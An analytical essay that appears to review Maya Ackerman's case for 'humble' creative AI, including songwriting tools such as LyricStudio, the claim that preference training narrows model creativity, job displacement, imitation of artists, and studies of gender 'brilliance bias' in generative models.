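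Ackerman extends the argument to ChatGPT in the section "The Humble Secret Behind ChatGPT". In her interview, she said that it succeeded because it lets people collaborate if they want to, and that companies should watch the committed users who do to learn how to develop a product. ChatGPT covers most of the co-creative spectrum, since one person can request a finished poem and another can ask for criticism of a draft. But it will write the whole poem for anyone who asks, and it doesn't routinely reduce its help as the user improves. Whether it serves as a coach depends largely on the user. Ackerman partly concedes this when she says that people's vocabulary and style have improved through using it "with a certain kind of intention".

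This is a weak explanation of ChatGPT's popularity. Ackerman gives no figures for how many users collaborate with it, and a product's most devoted users may want something different from everyone else. Millions of people could be using ChatGPT to answer a question or write an email. Her explanation also fits badly with her complaint, in the same interview, that companies such as OpenAI are trying to replace search with an all-knowing oracle. If they have built one, it may be popular simply because people like having their questions answered.

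### Writing without the machine

Ackerman told SuperDataScience that her favourite thing about LyricStudio is that it "makes you into a better pen and paper songwriter", and she says the effect lasts after people stop using the software. The claim is also advertising, since WaveAI charges $3 to $10 a month for the paid versions.

The 2021 paper's goal of making the machine unnecessary is also hard to reconcile with WaveAI's business, because a user who no longer needs help has less reason to subscribe, and Ackerman advises developers on how to keep users coming back. She could reply that accomplished songwriters still want ideas, and she mentions people at Universal Music who use WaveAI's tools. That is a reasonable defence of the product, but it abandons the paper's goal.

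In the paper, Cassion and colleagues were more cautious about LyricStudio, which they discussed as an "almost" humble machine. They praised its flexibility, its suggestions and its simple design, but did not say that it taught anybody to write. Of their two examples, they credited only Impro-Visor, a program that lets musicians practise improvising with a computer, with teaching its users. Their main criticism of LyricStudio was that it offered one line at a time, when some beginners might want more.

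Most of Ackerman's evidence for lasting improvement is her own experience and that of her users. She says her ability to write songs "really blew up" once she had her husband's prototype. Cheatley and colleagues report that ALYSIA's users often become more independent, editing more of its suggestions and eventually entering their own, but they give no figures. These accounts may well be accurate, but people who keep using a songwriting program also keep writing songs, and practice alone might have produced the same improvement. People who made no progress are also more likely to have given up and so to be missing from these accounts.

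Recent studies of songwriting tools mostly test what people can write with a tool, rather than what they can write alone. In *CoLyricist*, Yoshida, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first interviewed ten experienced hobbyists, who described fitting words to a melody as one of the hardest parts of writing lyrics. They then built a tool that rewrites a roughly drafted line to fit the tune while keeping its meaning. Sixteen people used it to write lyrics for a set melody, half of them experienced and half of them new to writing lyrics. Professional judges found the novices' lyrics comparable in quality to those of the experienced writers, given the limited time. That is an impressive result for the tool, but if it did the hardest part for the novices, their good lyrics are little evidence of what they could write without it.

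Kim and colleagues asked ten songwriters to write eight-bar choruses, once with Amuse and an existing AI assistant called Aria, and once with Aria alone. The songwriters felt better guided and closer to their creative goals when they had both programs. Because they had AI help each time, the comparison can't show whether either program changed their ability to write without it.

Skill gained with ALYSIA may also not carry over to writing without it. In the workflow that Ackerman and Loker described, ALYSIA does the divergent thinking by producing many melodies, and the person does the convergent thinking by choosing among them. Better judgement helps a songwriter throw away bad lines, but a songwriter without the tool also has to come up with the lines, and a person who always starts from a list of suggestions gets little practice at that. Ackerman's best answer is that people learn from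 good examples, as beginners do when they study other people's songs, and that users start to add lines of their own. The tool could plausibly both teach users and limit their practice, and the balance may depend on how soon they begin to write.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the software from the effect of practice. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) already uses such experiments to study divergent and convergent thinking. For LyricStudio, researchers could recruit people who had never written lyrics and randomly assign them to write for a month with or without the software. Everyone would then write a song on paper, and judges who didn't know which group each writer was in would rate the songs. A third group, using a program that wrote the whole lyric, would show whether a humble design affects what people learn. WaveAI has the software and many users, so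 it could run most of this experiment itself.

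## The criticism of how the industry builds generative AI

LyricStudio is Ackerman's alternative to what she thinks the large companies are doing wrong. She accuses them of training the creativity out of their models in pursuit of an all-knowing machine, and investors of paying them to replace people and keep users hooked. She also argues that correcting a biased model isn't enough, because its biases come from the society that produced its data.

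### The all-knowing oracle

Ackerman uses the term "all-knowing oracle" for an AI that people expect to give the one right answer to everything. She told SuperDataScience that the idea comes from science fiction and that investors believed it. In her view, it makes users too trusting, even when they ask a chatbot about their personal problems. It also leads companies to build convergent models, which favour safe, expected answers, whereas creative work needs divergent models that explore unlikely possibilities.

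Ackerman is right that no model will ever be infallible, and her advice to keep some doubt is sensible. But a reference work can be useful without being infallible, and songwriters also look things up. Her claim about how the companies train their models is more interesting.

Ackerman usually calls this training "alignment", and the Future of Life Institute's podcast had a segment titled "Alignment Damages Creativity". Preference training is a more exact name. A new language model will continue a text in any of the ways people might have written it. The company developing it then asks people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which they will prefer, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well.

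In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues explain why this narrows the range of answers. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Among equally good answers, the training raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of that preference and β is how firmly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. When α and β are equal, the power is two. The table uses invented numbers to show how squaring changes the probabilities of four possible next lines of a song.

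| Next line | Original probability | Squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |

Line D is no worse than before, but it now appears about once in 146 attempts instead of once in 20. ALYSIA's repeated draws have a similar effect on melodies, but its users choose how many draws to make, whereas preference training fixes the strength of the effect for everyone.

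Experiments confirm that the models' output is repetitive. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. A songwriter who switches to a competitor's model for a different metaphor will therefore probably get the river again. The result doesn't show that preference training is the only cause, since the models also learned from much of the same text, and people have long compared time to a river.

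The design researcher Saeema Ahmed-Kristensen told Koetsier, in *AI is killing creativity*, that ideas from 600 people varied more than those from standard AI models. Part of that gap may come from comparing many minds with a few models, because one person asked for 600 ideas would repeat themselves too. Williams (2026), in *In Search of "Weird Corners"*, had nine expert creatives try a deliberately convergent assistant. It helped them get started but often made their work less individual, and they wanted a collaborator that would challenge them.

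*Assistance not usurpation* calls the resulting limit on novelty "insurmountable", which is too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the variety is still in the model and that a different request can bring it out. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one. The most typical response to this request is a range of jokes rather than the single most typical joke. In creative writing, this method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues instead changed the training to reward the rarest good answers and penalise the most common bad ones. This made stories about 75 per cent more diverse at similar quality.

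These results support Ackerman's view that the companies could build more divergent models if they wanted to. They also show that the claim "alignment damages creativity" is too broad, because preference training narrows a model when it rewards familiarity but can reward variety instead. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend, and her objection doesn't apply to that aim. A model that gives a composer twenty ordinary melodies when asked for twenty strange ones needs more alignment in this sense.

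Ackerman also gives preference training a good deal of credit. In Kunstig Kunst's *AI, Theory of Mind, and the Rise of Humble Creative Machines* (2025), a podcast from the University of Agder in Norway, she recalled that GPT-2 could continue a line of text but nobody could tell it what they wanted. She said OpenAI's "massive investment" in alignment turned such models into something people could work with. The training that makes a chatbot's first suggestion predictable thus also lets a user ask for a more unusual one.

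### Mathematics and the checking of ideas

Ackerman treats the search for right answers as the opposite of the search for new ones. Results from mathematics are strong evidence against her. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, applied twice, needs 49. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems, and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

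Ackerman defines creative work as new and valuable, and a method that mathematicians had failed to find for decades meets that definition. Her November 2025 remark to SuperDataScience that AI "still struggles with some basic math" is out of date, as is the underlying view that a model is an "imagination engine" that behaves acceptably only when companies restrain it.

Novelty and correctness can go together here because a computer can check each answer. Line D in the table would appear about seven times in a thousand attempts, which is enough for a system that can make that many and recognise the good ones. This fits Bown's account of creative work, in which evaluation follows generation. Songs have no such test, and while a mathematical problem needs only one good solution, ten thousand songwriters who each receive the same metaphor all end up with a worse song. Ackerman's complaint therefore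 mostly holds in the arts, where she has spent her career, but it fails as a general account of what these models can do.

### Replacing workers and keeping users

Ackerman told SuperDataScience that investment funds have mostly followed one plan: "Pick a career, try to replace it with AI." According to AI-Curious, she thinks many well-funded tools are designed to replace creators, while tools that assist them are short of money. She runs a company that makes assistive tools, so she is competing for that investment herself.

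Her main reply to the investors is that people abandon a product that leaves them nothing to do. They upload their photographs to an app, enjoy the results once or twice, and don't return. Lensa, which turned selfies into fantasy portraits, fits this description. It topped Apple's download chart in December 2022 and soon lost popularity.

The success of Suno is harder to reconcile with Ackerman's criticism. Suno's users can type a sentence and receive a finished song, yet in November 2025 the company raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, with annual revenue of about $200 million. Many people will clearly pay for music they have hardly worked on, but revenue doesn't show how long subscribers stay or how much of each song they make themselves. Suno has also moved in the direction Ackerman recommends. In September 2025 it released Suno Studio, which lets users edit and arrange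 separate tracks. She says the company learned that its best users are people who want to make music. Figures on how long each kind of user stays would be better evidence than either the valuation or her experience at WaveAI.

The host of SuperDataScience quoted a broader claim from chapter 10, that "disempowerment doesn't scale" and human flourishing does. This is hard to believe as a prediction about business. Television reached most of the world while requiring almost nothing of its viewers, and slot machines are profitable because people can't stop playing them. Ackerman complains that the "addiction model" persists, which it probably wouldn't if it made no money. The claim is more convincing as a moral one. On Kunstig Kunst, she compared a good product to a healthy partner, who wants you to be strong and trusts you to stay, and a bad one to a partner who gets rid of your friends.

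She also told SuperDataScience that AI usually works much better with a human involved. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse on decisions but better on tasks that involved creating content. This supports Ackerman's claim for creative work but not much beyond it, and the experiments predate today's models. Good results from collaboration also don't guarantee anyone a job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied the freelance marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT's release and found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as writing, won about 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned about 5 per cent less.

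Ackerman's last argument is that replacing workers defeats itself, because somebody has to buy the products and without workers "the entire economy collapses". But if a company with a thousand employees and a million customers replaces every employee, it saves all their wages and loses at most one customer in a thousand. Each company gains by replacing its workers, even if all of them would suffer once every company had done the same. Ackerman acknowledges that everyone optimising for themselves fails collectively, but she presents this as a reason for business to wake up. It is a better argument for taxes or laws than for an appeal to investors. Even total replacement need not end in collapse if governments tax the owners of the machines and give the money to everyone else, though nothing guarantees that they would.

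### Imitating living artists

Chapter 12 discusses job displacement and then has a section on data, identity and intellectual property. On Kunstig Kunst, Ackerman said it is unethical to imitate a person without getting their permission and giving them a share of the revenue, however the technology works. She would treat an AI as a black box and judge it by what it does to people rather than by how it learned. She argues that society already treats people this way. Nobody regulates which songs a musician may listen to, but there are rules against impersonation.

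Ackerman gives the example of the actor Scarlett Johansson, who objected in 2024 that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. OpenAI said it had hired a different actor and had not meant to imitate Johansson, but it withdrew the voice. A rule about training data would not have helped her if none of her recordings were in the data. Ackerman also points out that campaigns against particular uses have worked faster than campaigns over training.

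Ackerman is sceptical that licensing would help most artists. A company might buy a million books for a million dollars, and the owners of large catalogues would benefit more than the writers. If a music model needs ten million songs, paying even $100 for each would cost a billion dollars. She also distrusts software that is supposed to trace a generated song back to its sources, because ideas in a brain can't be traced that way and she thinks a neural network is much the same. She prefers voluntary deals, such as the musician Grimes's offer to let people use her voice for half the royalties.

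The arithmetic is fair for a model that must be trained on everything, but Ackerman invented the price of a dollar a book. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train AI on their work. The larger weakness in her argument is that an AI can hurt artists without imitating any of them. A generator trained on the work of thousands of composers of background music can take work from all of them without sounding like any one of them, so it would pass her test for imitation. She also says that AI shouldn't displace jobs, but that rule is much harder to write than a ban on copying Johansson's voice.

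### Jung, genius and the mirror

Ackerman opens the second part of the book with a chapter on bias that draws on the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung. Jung believed that, beneath their personal unconscious, all humans share a collective unconscious that they inherit rather than learn. Ackerman usually says "collective consciousness" instead, by which she means the beliefs that members of a culture share and mistake for objective reality. In her view, companies made a brain out of a culture's writing and pictures, and anyone can now question it to find out what people in that culture believe.

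This is a loose use of Jung, because people learn what they put on the internet, and it varies from place to place. The sociologist Émile Durkheim's "collective consciousness", the beliefs common to the average members of a society, is a closer match. Jung's idea of the shadow, the part of ourselves that we deny because our family or society disapproves of it, fits Ackerman's argument better. She argues that sexism and racism are now in the collective shadow. People have these attitudes while believing they don't, and a model trained on their data displays them.

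The chapter section "Hanukkah Bagels" is named after her lightest example. She typed "Hanukkah" into the image generator Midjourney and got a German Christmas tree, and when she asked for a Hanukkah food she got bagels. She concludes that people in the West confuse Hanukkah with Christmas and Jewish food with bagels. That may be true, but the internet also has far more pictures of Christmas trees than of menorahs, and a model with too few examples of something will default to what was most common in its training data. The tree could therefore result from a shortage of data as easily as from people's confusion.

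The research behind the chapter concerns brilliance bias, the assumption that exceptional intellect is a male trait. Psychologists have found that five-year-old girls tend to associate brilliance with their own sex, but that by six or seven they do so less than boys do. *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models write about brilliant men and women differently. The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions each wrote 3,200 stories about people described as "brilliant", "super smart", a "genius" or a "brainiac", half of them women. Software then collected the verbs and adjectives attached to the characters, measured which words went with which sex, and scored them for qualities such as power and agency.

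In the newer model's stories, the fifteen words most typical of men included "created", "invented" and "developed", while the nearest equivalent for women, "invents", ranked twenty-first. The women scored lower on power, agency and influence, although the model wrote about them more warmly. In the original GPT-3's stories, typical words included "won" for men and "loved" and "cares" for women. The overall pattern is convincing, although "outsmarted" was also typical of women and some words differed only slightly. The researchers offer "hesitate" as a word for women, but it scored 0.317 for them and 0.256 for men.

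Because the prompts specified the character's sex, the stories can't show whether a model makes a genius male by default. Shihadeh (2026), in *Brilliance Bias in Generative AI*, a doctoral thesis that Ackerman supervised, examines this question in image generators. They mostly produced men in response to prompts for a "genius" or someone "brilliant", and this bias was strongest in Midjourney and DALL-E. In another experiment, Midjourney received a picture of a woman with a job title such as "Professor", and it consistently made women's faces more masculine for jobs that people associate with high intellect.

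Shihadeh (2023), however, reports that the image generator Craiyon drew men more often for "person" than for "genius person". Craiyon seems to depict people as male by default, and adding "genius" to the prompt weakened that tendency. A count of male geniuses therefore shows little about whether a generator associates brilliance with men unless researchers compare it with a count for ordinary people, as Shihadeh recommends.

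Ackerman says people usually respond to such findings by shouting at the companies. She would rather they first asked themselves whom they picture when they hear the word "genius", because they can't overcome a bias they won't admit to. She says we need "a better humanity first and a better AI second". Evidence for her view came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini model drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was inappropriate.

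Calling a model a mirror understates its developers' responsibility for what it produces. According to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, a 2023 Bloomberg analysis found women in 7 per cent of Stable Diffusion's images of doctors, when 39 per cent of American doctors were women. Ackerman could answer that the images reflect what people believe about doctors rather than the actual make-up of the profession, and she accepts that models often amplify bias. But the bias also differs between models that learned from much the same society. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,344 images from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and found that the bias varied with the platform and the prompt. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role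 stereotypes* describes a large increase in gender bias when researchers switched from French prompts to Spanish ones, although both languages mark a worker's sex in the same way.

A technical choice can amplify a bias through the same arithmetic that makes lyrics predictable. Suppose a model would draw a doctor as a man 61 per cent of the time and as a woman 39 per cent, matching the real proportions. If its developers adjust it to favour typical images, and this squares and rescales those probabilities, the split becomes 71 to 29. The developers have then added ten percentage points to the men's share without any change in anyone's beliefs.

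The case for fixing people first also depends on influence running only one way, from people to technology. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) asked participants to search Google for occupations, some using images and others text. Those who searched for images ended up with stronger associations between jobs and gender. Ackerman's own research group raised a similar concern in 2022. Santa Clara University's *Can AI Be Sexist?* described how gender-biased stories could discourage people from entering fields that men have dominated. Midjourney has corrected its Hanukkah pictures since Ackerman wrote about them, and it did not have to wait for the West to learn more about Hanukkah first.
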